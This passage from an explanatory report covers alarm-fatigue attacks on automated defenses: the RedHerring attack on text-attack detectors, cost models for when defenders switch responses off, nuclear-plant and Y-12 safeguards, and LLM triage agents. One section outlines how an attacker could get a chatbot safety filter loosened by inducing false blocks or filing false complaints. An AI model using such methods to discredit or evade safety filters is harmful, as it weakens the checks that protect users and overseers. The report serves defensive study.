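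RedHerring sets off the attack detector by adding words to a post, but leaves the classifier's label correct, whereas an ordinary attacker changes a few words to make the classifier get the label wrong. A language model proposes the words, and the program keeps those that have the desired effect without changing the meaning much. The moderator then sees an alarm about a post that the classifier has labeled correctly. Rusert argues that after enough of these false alarms, the company may spend money on a new detector or give up on such detectors.

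Rusert tested the attack on four datasets, one of news articles and three of film reviews, with three detectors and several classifiers. Detection accuracy fell by an average of 20 to 71 points, depending on the dataset and detector. In one test, a detector wrongly flagged about 180 in 1,000 news articles. After RedHerring altered the articles, the detector flagged 685, and the classifier still labeled 673 of those correctly. Classifiers usually became slightly more accurate, because the program rejects any word that would make them fail. Short texts were the easiest to exploit, since one added word changes them more.

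Three people then judged 120 texts. RedHerring had altered 40 of them, an ordinary attack had altered another 40, and the rest were untouched. The judges saw each text with the classifier's label and the detector's verdict, and said whether they thought an attack was under way. The majority agreed with the detector's verdict on 87% of the untouched texts, 67% of those from the ordinary attack and 41% of those from RedHerring.

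Rusert takes the low figure as evidence of distrust, but the study measured only disagreement about individual texts. It did not test whether the three people would trust the detector less the next time, and they could not ignore it or switch it off. They also agreed only moderately with one another. The laboratory research on false alarms makes some loss of trust likely, but it remains an assumption that a company would then abandon its detector.

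In a sense the detector's alarms were correct, because its job is to recognize texts that somebody has altered to mislead a machine, and somebody had altered these. They looked false because the classifier had still labeled the texts correctly. A moderator who knew about RedHerring could take an alarm on a correctly labeled text as a sign that someone was trying to discredit the detector, and might then trust the detector more.

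Rusert proposes using the classifier's confidence as a defense. An ordinary attack tends to lower it, but RedHerring is designed not to, so the system can ignore an alarm when confidence is high. For one detector on news articles, a cut-off of about 0.9 raised accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9% to 82.6%. But detection of ordinary attacks fell from 96.8% to 88.9%, so the share of missed attacks more than tripled, from about 3% to 11%.

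That may be a reasonable tradeoff if RedHerring texts are common. But the confidence check in effect excludes some texts from detection, so an attacker who can fool the classifier with high confidence will also get past the detector. Retraining one of the detectors on RedHerring texts avoided this problem but recovered only 5 to 9 points.

### False blocks in the safety filters of language models

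Companies that offer chatbots often use a similar safeguard, a separate classifier that blocks requests or answers it classifies as harmful. False blocks annoy paying customers, so a company has a commercial reason to relax a filter that blocks too much. Rusert did not test such filters. The closest experiment used T5, an older and much smaller language model, as the classifier, and the two detectors that worked with it lost between 68 and 80 points of accuracy.

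An attacker who only gets his own requests blocked will achieve little, because the company sees one account that keeps triggering the filter and may close it. To make the filter look bad, he has to get other customers' harmless requests blocked. He might do this through the filter's training data, as with SpamBayes, or through text in a document that many people ask the chatbot to summarize. The second method resembles RedHerring, since the document is harmless and a person who reads it will conclude that the filter made a mistake.

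An attacker could loosen a filter more directly by filing false complaints. If a company retrains its filter on reports of wrongful blocks, false reports may make the filter more permissive without anyone at the company deciding that it should be. Checking a sample of the reports by hand would catch crude attempts, but it takes staff time.

RedHerring also relied on unlimited queries to both the classifier and the detector, and on access to their confidence scores. Attackers on a chatbot may not have this access. An attacker who sees only whether a request went through would need many more attempts to find text that reliably triggers the filter, and the company can log each attempt.

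## When it pays a defender to switch a response off

An automatic response can be worth keeping even when nearly all the alarms that trigger it are false. That depends on how much harm the response does after a false alarm, how much it prevents in a real attack, and how often each occurs. A defender can weigh these factors carefully and still decide to switch the response off, as an attacker wants.

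### The break-even rule

Suppose that responding to a real attack saves the defender an amount B, and responding to a false alarm costs an amount C. B is a net figure, so it already allows for the disruption that the response causes during a real attack. The response pays for itself while its average gain per alarm is at least as large as its average loss:

precision · B ≥ (1 − precision) · C

Rearranging gives the break-even rule:

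precision ≥ C / (B + C)

If B is 500 times C, the break-even precision is 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. The response is then worth keeping even if 499 of every 500 alarms are false.

Doctors face the same choice when they are unsure of a diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how likely a disease must be before treatment makes sense. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating a healthy patient. This is the rule above with H in place of C. Pauker and Kassirer also allowed for ordering a test first. A defender can likewise ask an analyst to check an alarm if the attack is slow enough.

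*Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) applies this reasoning to computer security. It assumes that missing an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm, and uses figures similar to those of a real detector in a 1998 test. If fewer than about 7 in 100 million sessions were intrusions, the defender should ignore every alarm. If more than about 7 in 1,000 were, the defender should treat every session as an intrusion. Between those rates, the defender should respond to alarms, but set the detector to be less sensitive the rarer intrusions are.

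The test data contained 43 intrusions among 660,000 sessions in one day. At the best setting for that intrusion rate, the detector would catch 72% of the intrusions and raise about 99 false alarms. An attacker would have to induce more than 15,000 further alarms a day before the defender would do better to ignore every alarm. But the test's designers included the intrusions on purpose, and far fewer extra alarms would be enough at an organization that rarely suffers a real attack.

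### A worked example

In an invented example, a company's software isolates any computer that raises a certain alarm. Isolating a computer during a real attack saves $1,000,000, and isolating a healthy one costs $2,000 in lost work. The company suffers one real attack every 24 months on average and has 10 ordinary false alarms a month.

The response saves about $41,667 a month ($1,000,000 divided by 24) and costs $20,000, so the company should keep it. The alarm's precision is about 0.4%, roughly twice the break-even level.

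Now an attacker induces 11 false alarms a month, bringing the total to 21. Together they cost $42,000, slightly more than the response saves, so switching it off looks right even to an alert and careful defender.

In general, the number of induced alarms a month must exceed

a · B / C − f

where a is the average number of real attacks a month and f is the number of ordinary false alarms. The table changes one figure at a time.

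| Company | Induced alarms needed each month |
|---|---|
| As described above | 11 |
| A false isolation costs $100 instead of $2,000 | 407 |
| A real attack comes every 6 months instead of every 24 | 74 |
| The response saves $5,000,000 instead of $1,000,000 | 95 |
| There are 20 ordinary false alarms a month instead of 10 | 1 |

The last row fits the Athens case, where the gallery's faulty equipment had already used up most of the guards' patience. A long period without real attacks also helps the attacker, because a company that has not suffered one for years may lower its estimate of a.

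### Faults or warnings

In its calculation, the company implicitly assumes that the chance of a real attack stays at 4.17% a month (1 in 24) when the number of false alarms doubles, as if the extra alarms had nothing to do with an attack.

With 21 false alarms a month, even a slight suspicion that raises the monthly chance of an attack from 4.17% to 4.2% is enough to make the response pay for itself again. In a larger campaign with 50 induced alarms, the 60 false alarms cost $120,000, so the chance of an attack would have to reach 12%.

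Suppose the company thinks that anyone deliberately causing the alarms would have a 50% chance of attacking within the month. A one-in-six suspicion that somebody is doing so would then be enough to raise the total chance of an attack to about 12.5%. This tactic therefore depends on the defender believing that the alarms are faults. Sending more alarms raises the cost of the response but also makes a fault a less believable explanation.

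The company also assumes that attacks are equally likely whether the response is on or off, but an alarm-fatigue attacker waits until it is off. While the response is on, the company's records contain only false alarms, so it seems to save nothing even though it is the reason the attacker has not struck. If switching it off leads to a $1,000,000 attack within a month, the company loses as much as nearly two years of false alarms would have cost at $42,000 a month.

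### What the attacker risks

Suppose each induced alarm gives the defender a 1% chance of tracing the attacker, independently of the others. The attacker then has about a 90% chance of inducing 11 alarms without being traced, but less than a 2% chance of inducing 407. So a cheaper response protects the company largely by making the attacker risk being traced more times. The 1% is illustrative and may be much too high for an attacker on a network.

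The attacker also needs time. If managers review costs every three months, the attacker may have to induce 33 alarms before anyone reconsiders the response, which lowers the chance of staying undetected to about 72%. The response must then stay loosened until the real attack is over. The attack in Athens took minutes, but an intruder copying a company's files might need weeks. If the induced alarms stop, false alarms fall back to 10 a month and the response is worth having again, so the attacker must keep inducing alarms or count on nobody repeating the calculation. At Guam, the warnings stayed suppressed for two and a half years.

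Huang and Zhu modeled alarm floods in RADAMS, giving the attacker a budget of $270 a day and charging 4 cents for each real attack. When a feint cost a tenth as much as a real attack, the risk to the defender rose steadily with the share of feints. When a feint cost half as much, a roughly equal mix of the two did the most harm. At that mix, the budget paid for about 9,000 events a day.

The prices are assumptions, and the budget covers only the cost of producing the events, not the risk of getting caught. The equal mix also suits a flood much better than an alarm-fatigue attack. An attacker who wants the defender to blame faulty equipment has reason to avoid real attacks until the end, because if the defender discovered one, all the earlier alarms would look suspicious.

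### Game models of automated defense

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, so it suits this problem, where the attacker and the defender react to each other. Most published models of automated defense include false alarms, but only as background noise that the attacker does not control.

In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) simulated a ransomware attacker spreading through a network of 50 computers. False alarms came at a fixed rate, whatever the attacker did. In their theory, the defender knows this rate and becomes more confident that an attacker is present when there are more alarms than expected. The defender responds once that confidence passes a threshold. Each response counts against the defender because it can disrupt people's work.

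Galinkin and colleagues trained one defending program against an attacker who could see everything the defender saw, and another against an attacker who could see only compromised computers and their neighbors. The first defender did worse on average. It used the most disruptive response, resetting a computer to its original state, in 41.85% of its moves, compared with 33.4% for the second. They conclude that overestimating an attacker makes a defender overreact to false alarms. This is plausible, but the percentages count all resets, not just those that followed false alarms.

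If an attacker triggered false alarms against such a defender, the extra alarms would at first raise suspicion and bring more responses, the opposite of what he wanted. He would succeed only if the defender came to believe that the normal rate of false alarms had risen. Galinkin and colleagues keep that rate fixed, so their simulation cannot show how easily this might happen.

Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, derived a threshold for isolating a network automatically. The defender isolates it when the estimated chance of an attack reaches

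cost of isolation / expected loss if nobody intervenes

They assume that isolation costs the same whether or not the attack is real, so B is the expected loss minus the cost of isolation. The formula is again C/(B + C).

The paper illustrates the threshold with the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts. With an isolation cost of $15 million and an expected loss of about $68.4 million, the threshold is 21.9%. Increasing the isolation cost to $35 million raises the threshold to 51.1%. The $15 million is roughly the ransom that another casino company, Caesars Entertainment, reportedly paid that year. A ransom is a poor estimate of the cost of isolating a network, so defenders should not base their settings on the 21.9% figure.

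Hossain and Calboreanu add that defenders can adjust the expected background rate of events to prevent cascades of false alarms. This adjustment has the same weakness as a detector that retrains, because an attacker could use harmless events to raise the expected rate before the real attack. They did not test this case, and they list the model's simple treatment of alarms among its limitations.

A defender may also give up a defense because the work it interrupts is worth too much. In *CyGym*, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025) simulated an intruder modeled on Volt Typhoon, a group that has broken into critical infrastructure in the United States. The defender earned money when computers completed their work and lost some when a defensive action interrupted that work. As the work became more valuable or defense more expensive, the defender scanned for intruders less often, and in extreme cases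 it stopped defending.

They also tried a fixed routine of weekly scans and monthly resets. Against the strongest attacker, this reduced the attacker's gains by about a third compared with no defense, but it lowered the defender's score from −38 with no defense to −442. The size of the gap depends on the costs they chose, but here the defender was better off doing nothing, even though the routine hurt the attacker.

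Galinkin and colleagues found that their defender was less sensitive to cost. Its strategy stayed much the same when they raised or lowered the cost of every action in the same proportion. The reason may be that their defender earned its reward only by defeating or outlasting the attacker, while the CyGym defender could earn money with an intruder still in the network. Most companies are closer to the CyGym defender, since they can operate for months without noticing an intruder.

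Other models cover parts of the problem. In *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (2022), the overall number of alarms made little difference to attackers when the detector was good at catching them. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) gives the attacker full knowledge of what the defender sees and does, which would greatly help an alarm-fatigue attacker. But this attacker chooses only when to begin and end an intrusion, and cannot set off harmless alarms beforehand.

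In *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021), the defender periodically picks a detector's threshold at random to balance the burden of false alarms against the harm from an attacker who tries to stay below the threshold. Random changes might also hinder an alarm-fatigue attacker, who couldn't be sure that a loosened setting would still be in place at the time of the attack.

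### Blame and divided costs

In these models, a single defender bears all the losses and adds them up correctly. In a real organization, the manager who authorized an automatic response may be blamed when it cuts off healthy computers but get little credit when it stops an attack before anyone notices.

In the MGM example, one highly reliable alarm raises the estimated chance of an attack from 2% to 37.9%. That is above the threshold, so the defender should isolate the network. The expected loss from waiting is about $26 million, and isolation costs $15 million. But about 62% of such isolations would be responses to false alarms. A manager who had just spent $15 million on a false alarm might struggle to persuade the board that the decision was right.

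Doctors' decisions also often differ from the threshold rule. Djulbegovic and colleagues mention regret among the explanations researchers have tried, and their own model lets people weigh the harms of treatment differently from the harms of disease. Suppose the manager in the worked example minds a dollar lost to a false isolation twice as much as a dollar lost to an intruder. Each false alarm then counts as $4,000, and the 10 ordinary ones count as $40,000. That is just under the $41,667 that the response saves, so one induced alarm is enough to make the manager want to switch the response off.

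Losses from attacks and the costs of false isolations may also fall on different departments. If only a tenth of the loss from an attack would fall on the sales department, the response saves that department about $4,167 a month. If its staff suffer all the false isolations, the department loses $20,000 a month. A sales director who controlled the response would want it off even before any attacker appeared. A security team that bore none of the cost of outages would have no financial reason to turn it off, however many alarms an attacker induced. The attacker would then have to rely on complaints reaching someone senior enough to overrule the team.

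Defenders often switch a response off without making this calculation. *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026), drawing on earlier surveys, reports that overloaded analysts often disable rules or pass alarms to colleagues. An analyst who disables a rule at the end of a long shift has probably not estimated B or C, and may disable it well before the eleventh induced alarm.

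## Designing responses that withstand repeated provocation

An analyst who disables a detection rule at the end of a long shift makes a small change that is easy to justify and that nobody is likely to reverse. Defenders can make such changes harder, or make them less tempting by reducing the disruption false alarms cause. Most methods for doing this come from nuclear security or from ordinary advice on managing computer alarms. Their designers were mainly thinking of faults and overwork, so it is uncertain how well these methods would work against an attacker who triggers false alarms deliberately.

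### Treating a rise in alarms as an alarm

An alarm-fatigue attack depends on the defender blaming false alarms on faults. A defender can therefore adopt a rule that an unexplained rise in false alarms starts an investigation, and that nobody may loosen the response until the investigation ends. Under this rule, the guard in Athens would have called for help or stayed near the balcony door when the alarms kept going off.

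The company in the earlier worked example had 10 ordinary false alarms a month, and an attacker had to induce 11 more a month before its automatic isolation stopped paying for itself. If ordinary false alarms occur independently, 18 or more will come in about 1.4% of months, or roughly once in six years. If the company investigates whenever the monthly count reaches 18, an attacker who adds 11 alarms a month has an 87% chance of triggering an investigation in the first month and about 1 chance in 450 of getting through three months without one.

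Real faults often come in clusters. One bad software update can set off the same alarm on 500 laptops, so the company would need a higher limit or somebody who quickly recognizes such causes. The rule also works least well at companies that already have many false alarms, where the attack is easiest. If a company has 20 ordinary false alarms a month, the attacker needs to add only one, which a count won't reveal. That company should repair its faulty detectors first. It can also count alarms by source, because six alarms from one door in an evening stand out even in a building with many faults.

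An attacker could adapt by adding alarms slowly, so that each month looks much like the last. To prevent this, the defender can base the limit on alarms with a known cause. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires power reactors to record the cause of every alarm, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Doing the same would be expensive for a security operations center with thousands of false alarms a week, but it could investigate a random sample thoroughly.

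Somebody also has to be responsible for noticing the rise. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) recommends an accountable "System Owner" who authorizes changes to the software that collects alarms and the software that responds to them automatically. The American agency CISA and other governments' agencies helped produce this advice (CISA, *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation*). The System Owner, who has not spent the day answering alarms, could also receive reports of unexplained rises.

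The owner could also track the share of alarms that get no verdict. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* includes this share in its definition of alarm fatigue and lets each organization set its own limit. An attacker might try to tire the owner as well, but each rise would take many induced alarms and prompt another search for their source.

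### Requiring a second kind of sensor

A defender can wait for a second detector to confirm an alarm before taking a disruptive step. Suppose the company in the earlier example, which has 100,000 events a day, adds a second detector with the same error rates as the first and isolates a computer only when both flag the same event. If their errors are independent, false isolations fall from about 1,000 a day to about 10. The company still responds to nearly all the attacks, and precision rises from about 1% to about 50%.

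Independence between detectors is hard to achieve, however. Two motion sensors in the same hall will both react to a cat. A better pair would be a network detector and a program on the target computer that reports whether a suspicious packet had any effect. An outsider can easily set off the first, but setting off the second usually requires breaking in, so the attacker loses the safety of staying outside.

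Requiring confirmation also makes the defender slower and more likely to miss attacks. If the second sensor catches 80% of attacks, the response will miss at least a fifth of them. An attacker may also find a method that the second sensor does not detect, or disable that sensor. The defender should therefore never treat a broken sensor as one that has found nothing. The NRC requires alarm systems to signal when a component fails, and to show operators video at the same time as the alarm.

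The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends software that combines data from several sources, and several executives quoted in SecurityWeek's *Alert Fatigue Is Becoming a Security Threat of Its Own* favor the same approach. One of them, Michael Brown of Presidio, says analysts should work only on incidents that software has assembled from related alarms. This would reduce noise, but nobody would look at an attack that only one sensor can detect. It is safer to require confirmation before a disruptive response and have analysts review a share of the unconfirmed alarms.

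### Starting with a narrow response

Defenders can benefit from starting with a milder response, because the less each false alarm disrupts work, the more false alarms an attacker must provoke before defenders loosen the response. For example, the software might block a suspicious laptop from connecting to machines it has never contacted, but leave email working. If nothing else looks wrong after half an hour, the software lifts the restriction. Many employees would not notice, so complaints would take much longer to reach a manager.

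The software should escalate only when a different kind of evidence appears. If three alarms from the same sensor are enough to trigger full isolation, an attacker can cause that disruptive response by repeating one harmless action three times.

A narrow response gives a real intruder more freedom. Some intruders spread to other machines within seconds, so the first step must at least block that movement. An intruder could still steal files from the laptop or use a server the laptop contacts every day. The intruder could also wait for the restriction to end, so the alarm should stay on record afterward.

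The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that automatic responses can mistake ordinary behavior for an attack and disrupt services. It advises organizations to involve engineers, developers and legal staff in deciding what to automate, and says automatic response is usually unsuitable for those without an experienced security team. Its list of possible responses includes isolating a system, blocking traffic and revoking credentials, but does not rank them by how disruptive they are. The case for starting with the mildest response therefore rests on the cost calculation and on examples such as Taiwan's switch from sending fighters to tracking from the ground.

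### Making exclusions expire

Even careful defenders sometimes need exclusions, and these tend to stay in place. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that organizations can copy. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. The study estimates that about 87% of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added.

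Of the exclusions that were withdrawn, 76% were withdrawn within a year. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that people review a rule when it raises an alarm, and an exclusion stops the alarms that would have prompted a review. A rule's importance made no clear difference to whether its exclusions were withdrawn. Of 71 exclusions on rules that were the collection's only protection against a particular technique, 63 were still in force, about the same share as where other rules covered the technique.

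In one case, a rule flagged programs that load a Windows component used for backup copies, as ransomware does just before it encrypts files. In October 2022 a maintainer exempted everything in the standard program folders and left a comment asking users to list the exact programs they ran instead. The broad exemption was still in the rule three and a half years later.

These figures come from a shared collection, and a company may manage its own exclusions better or worse. One author checked a sample by hand and confirmed 83% of the exclusions the counting method had detected. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also observed no attackers. But an intruder without special privileges could match about 64% of the file locations and names in the exclusions by choosing a suitable filename. Since the collection is public, an attacker can look up which names to use.

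An expiry date limits how long an attacker can use an exclusion. Once the exclusion expires, the attacker must provoke the alarms again and risk being traced. If a 3CX customer had exempted the app for only three days, the exclusion would have ended before the harmful stage of the attack on 3CX.

The drawback of letting exclusions expire is that the alarms return and somebody must decide again. If a company had as many file exclusions as Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined (5,336) and let each one expire after a year, its staff would have to review about 21 every working day. Staff would probably start renewing exclusions without looking at them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran instead propose starting with exclusions that are both broad and easy for an intruder to match, which were about 12% of the total. Staff could leave alone the 18% that were narrow and required special privileges.

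*Reviewing and updating XDR suppression rules*, customer advice from the security company WithSecure, gives another reason for regular reviews. A company may stop using a tool but keep the exclusion for it, which would then hide an intruder's use of the same tool.

### Who may switch a defense off

In Athens, the guard who was tired of the alarms could disable them by himself. At a US power reactor, an operator can change the status of a detection point only if a second operator in a separate alarm station agrees. The second operator might ask questions that the first is too annoyed to consider, and an attacker must convince both of them that the equipment is faulty.

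Two people who have watched the same false alarms all night may well agree too quickly, as the offices that suppressed the warnings at Guam reportedly did. An approver who has not been answering the alarms and would share the blame for a missed attack is likely to be more careful.

Requiring approval can also do harm in an emergency. If an automatic response is disconnecting a hospital's computers, someone on the spot must be able to stop it. The NRC lets nuclear plants suspend security measures when an emergency or severe weather leaves no adequate alternative. A senior reactor operator normally has to approve the suspension, and the plant must report it and restore the measures as soon as conditions permit. A company could let one person stop a response for an hour, after which it would restart automatically, and notify the system owner of the stop. An attacker could still use the hour,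 but would have to be ready when it began.

A second approver does not help if an intruder can change the settings without approval. The NRC therefore requires alarm devices and the lines from them to reveal tampering. The software company Elastic offers a comparable rule for Amazon's cloud service, where an intruder can stop an activity log from recording administrative commands while the log still appears to be working normally. The rule raises an alarm when anyone makes this change, so the owner would also learn if a tired administrator had loosened the defense. Administrators sometimes have good reasons to make the change, however, so the rule can also produce false alarms.

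### Substitute guards at nuclear plants

When a sensor fails or has to be switched off, the NRC requires a nuclear plant to use a "compensatory measure", such as a guard at the fence. The measure must protect the plant as effectively as the equipment it replaces, and staff must put it in place within a time set in the plant's security plan. An attacker who gets a sensor switched off should therefore still face a guard or an equivalent measure.

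*Acceptable Compensatory Measures for Intrusion Detection Hardware Outage*, an older NRC staff guideline by Clark, says perimeter sensors exist to start a response the moment someone enters. A guard who walks past once an hour would not do this.

Posting guards in place of degraded security equipment is expensive. *Methodology for Risk Informed Assessment of Physical Security Compensatory Measures* (Yadav, 2026), a presentation from Idaho National Laboratory, reports that security equipment at a single facility is degraded for more than 2,000 hours a year. Covering those hours would take one guard about a full working year if each outage needs only one guard. Plants usually post guards immediately, and the NRC has found that some do so even when its rules do not require it. An attacker who kept provoking false alarms until staff switched off sensor after sensor could use up many guard hours.

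Yadav proposes that plants act immediately after serious failures but allow 36 or 72 hours for lesser ones, depending on how much a failure weakens the plant's defenses in simulated attacks. He has applied this only to a hypothetical plant with 12 perimeter sectors and 7 attack scenarios. The approach would save money when equipment fails by chance. But an attacker would wear out the sector he planned to cross, so an outage there could be much more dangerous than the average across several scenarios. The attacker might also learn that a lesser failure can go uncovered for three days.

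### The break-in at Y-12

A break-in at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, shows how a substitute can fail. The plant belongs to the US Department of Energy (DOE), so the NRC's rules did not apply. Early on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them in her eighties, cut through three fences and reached the building that stores the plant's highly enriched uranium. They set off many alarms in the fence line, according to a federal official's letter reported by Oak Ridge Today. They painted slogans on the building and hammered on its wall.

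The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that the guards learned of the alarms immediately but did not promptly send anyone to look. One officer inside the building pointed a movable camera at the area but did not notice the intruders it showed. Another silenced a local alarm without looking outside. Officers who heard hammering assumed it was maintenance, because workers often arrived at night unannounced.

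*Y-12 Drops Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article by the watchdog group POGO, says a single guard arrived 20 minutes later. He stayed in his vehicle briefly, taking a call from a supervisor, and told the inspectors he noticed the activists only when they walked up to surrender.

A fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. Y-12 did not classify cameras as critical, so staff could postpone repairs. In place of broken equipment, the plant relied on compensatory measures such as sending an officer to look when an alarm sounded. The officer was supposed to provide a second view in place of the camera, but on the night of the break-in he arrived too late.

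The substitute also relied on people staying attentive, which repeated false alarms make harder. A working camera can show an operator within seconds whether anyone is at the fence. Without a camera, somebody has to walk or drive there for every alarm, including the false ones. Y-12 had cut its patrols to save money, and officers often learned that a camera was broken only when they tried to use it.

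Compensatory measures for broken equipment also made repairs seem less urgent. Federal officials told the inspectors that they could not press the contractor to repair equipment while these measures were in place. One added that cost could make the measures permanent. Pantex, another nuclear weapons plant, required federal approval for such measures, but Y-12 did not. Y-12's officials received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody assessed the combined effect of the outages on a given part of the site.

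The table compares Y-12 with some of the NRC's current rules for power reactors.

| NRC rule | Y-12 in July 2012 |
|---|---|
| A substitute must protect as well as the failed equipment did | An officer was supposed to go and look, but nobody went promptly |
| Operators must see video together with the alarm | A fixed camera covering the area had been out for about six months |
| Staff must test detection equipment for performance as well as basic operation | Staff checked only that a device was sending a signal |
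| People independent of the program must review it at least every two years | Good ratings relied on the contractors' own assessments |

Following these rules would probably have helped, but Y-12 also broke its own rules, including one that barred officers from checking an alarm with a movable camera unless the camera was locked in position. A federal assessment in May 2012 had found that the plant was very likely to detect intruders. The alarms did work, but the assessment had not covered the response to them. An independent review therefore has to include the guards as well as the sensors.

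It is hard to say how much the false alarms contributed to the break-in. At a House Armed Services Committee hearing on it, Representative Jim Cooper said the system gave hundreds of false alarms a day, but he cited no source for the number (*Nuclear Security*, 2013). Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023) reports that a separate DOE review in September 2012 listed high false-alarm rates, camera outages and improper guard response among the causes. A senior security official told the inspector general's staff that false alarms and the overuse of compensatory measures may have made the guards complacent.

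Nothing in these accounts suggests that the activists caused false alarms beforehand. Y-12 is evidence that alarm fatigue and weak substitutes can undermine an expensive defense, but the plant did not face an alarm-fatigue attack. An intruder who had first spent a few weeks triggering alarms at the fence would presumably have met an even slower response.

After the break-in, Y-12 took steps to reduce false alarms and reclassified its cameras as critical. One of the repaired cameras failed again within days. POGO later wrote that the government had spent $50 million on new security systems without getting the guards and sensors to work together. At the hearing, the inspector general, Gregory Friedman, said efforts to fix the department's security problems tended to evaporate over time. So the plant needs somebody to keep checking the repairs and substitutes long after an inquiry has ended.

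### Testing a defense by provoking it

None of the publications cited for these measures tests them against someone who deliberately causes false alarms. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends regular exercises, with outside testers if necessary, and lists techniques to try, such as copying passwords from a computer's memory or scanning the network from inside. These exercises check whether a real attack raises an alarm and triggers the right response, but not whether defenders would still have the response switched on after a month of harmless alarms.

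A red team could test whether automatic responses withstand repeated provocation by setting off harmless alarms for several weeks, then simulating an attack that the original settings would have stopped. A few senior people would know about the exercise and keep a list of the provoked alarms. Afterwards, they could count the exclusions staff had written and compare response times with those at a similar site without the provoked alarms. They would also have to watch for real intruders throughout and undo every change, because the exercise might leave the organization less protected. These precautions make the exercise more expensive than an ordinary test, and few managers will want to tire their own staff on purpose.

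The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already inspects nuclear plants by staging mock attacks, and these inspections would suit a shorter version of this test. Inspectors could set off the fence alarms on several nights before a mock attack and see whether the guards still came promptly.

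## What changes when AI systems sort the alarms

An AI system can take over the triage that tires analysts. It does not get bored or annoyed, so in principle it can investigate the thousandth alarm as carefully as the first, and an attacker would gain nothing by provoking false alarms. Companies that sell such systems make a similar argument. *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026) quotes the chief executive of one such company, Prophet Security, as saying that the most successful organizations use AI to "investigate every alert".

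There is some evidence that AI systems judge alarms consistently. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company and ran 169 of its alarms twice through a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Each alarm got the same verdict both times. But a model that misjudges one kind of attack may also misjudge it every time, and an attacker who discovers this can rely on it.

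### How a triage agent works

A triage agent is a language model that can search the company's records. Suppose a rule flags a successful login to an employee's email. The agent receives the alarm, which lists the rule, the time, the computer and the account. It chooses a search, such as all logins to that account in the past hour. After reading the results, it either searches again or gives a verdict with its reasons. An analyst investigates if the agent escalates the alarm, but probably nobody will look at it again if the agent closes it.

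In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues tested five ways of organizing such an agent. Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays a recorded four-day attack scenario and the ordinary activity around it through standard alarm software. They used 1,247 of the resulting alarms. The attack produced 225 of these, mostly through scans of a website for hidden pages and known weaknesses. All five agents used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that was well behind the best available when the study appeared.

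The best of the five ran up to three searches before deciding, and it still closed 40.4% of the attack alarms. The worst closed 70.2%.

The agents often made mistakes when their searches found nothing. One agent, which chose each search after reading the previous result, closed 98.6% of attack alarms when no search returned any records and 30.3% when at least one did. A search for the wrong hour or username can come back empty even if the attack is in the records. The guard in Athens made a similar mistake when he saw nobody at the balcony door and decided the alarm was broken. An induced alarm normally leaves nothing to find, so an agent that treats an empty search as proof of a false alarm will close the induced alarms and may then close the real one for the same reason.

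Asking the agents to check their own work made their verdicts less accurate. One agent changed 95 verdicts on review, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. Another corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The agents searched no more thoroughly before closing an alarm than before escalating it, although a wrong closure is the more dangerous error. More computing did not help by itself, since the agent that processed the least text found the most attacks and the one that processed the most found the fewest.

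### Demanding more evidence before closing an alarm

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among four components. The Strategist chooses what to search for and proposes a verdict. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches. The Adversary, which isn't given the Strategist's reasoning, looks for facts that contradict the verdict or gaps in the evidence. The Judge either decides or requests another round of searches. It can escalate an alarm only if there is a concrete sign of an attack. It can close one only if there is positive evidence of a harmless explanation, or if the search was complete enough to justify closing it.

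In one case, the Strategist interpreted seven email logins within three minutes as an attack. The Adversary pointed out that none had failed and none came from outside the company's network, which suggested that a mail program was reconnecting. The Judge correctly closed the alarm.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alarms, or 3.1%, and sent only 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones to analysts. It made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alarm and 2.3 before escalating one. To find out which components mattered, Tsegai and colleagues removed some of them in a test with 300 alarms, including 54 from the attack. The counts below follow from their published rates. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes.

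| Models taking part | Attack alarms escalated (of 54) | Harmless alarms escalated (of 246) | Tokens per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone caught as many attack alarms as the full team, so much of the improvement probably comes from its instructions to treat a missed attack as far worse than an unnecessary escalation, and not to assume an alarm is harmless because no related events were found. The debate seems mainly to have removed a few false escalations, and it took more than five times as much computing. Differences of one or two alarms mean little in a test this small.

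Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the instructions using other alarms from the same scenario, which may have inflated the result. But on a second scenario with different attacks, AIDA escalated 19 of 20 attack alarms and only two harmless ones.

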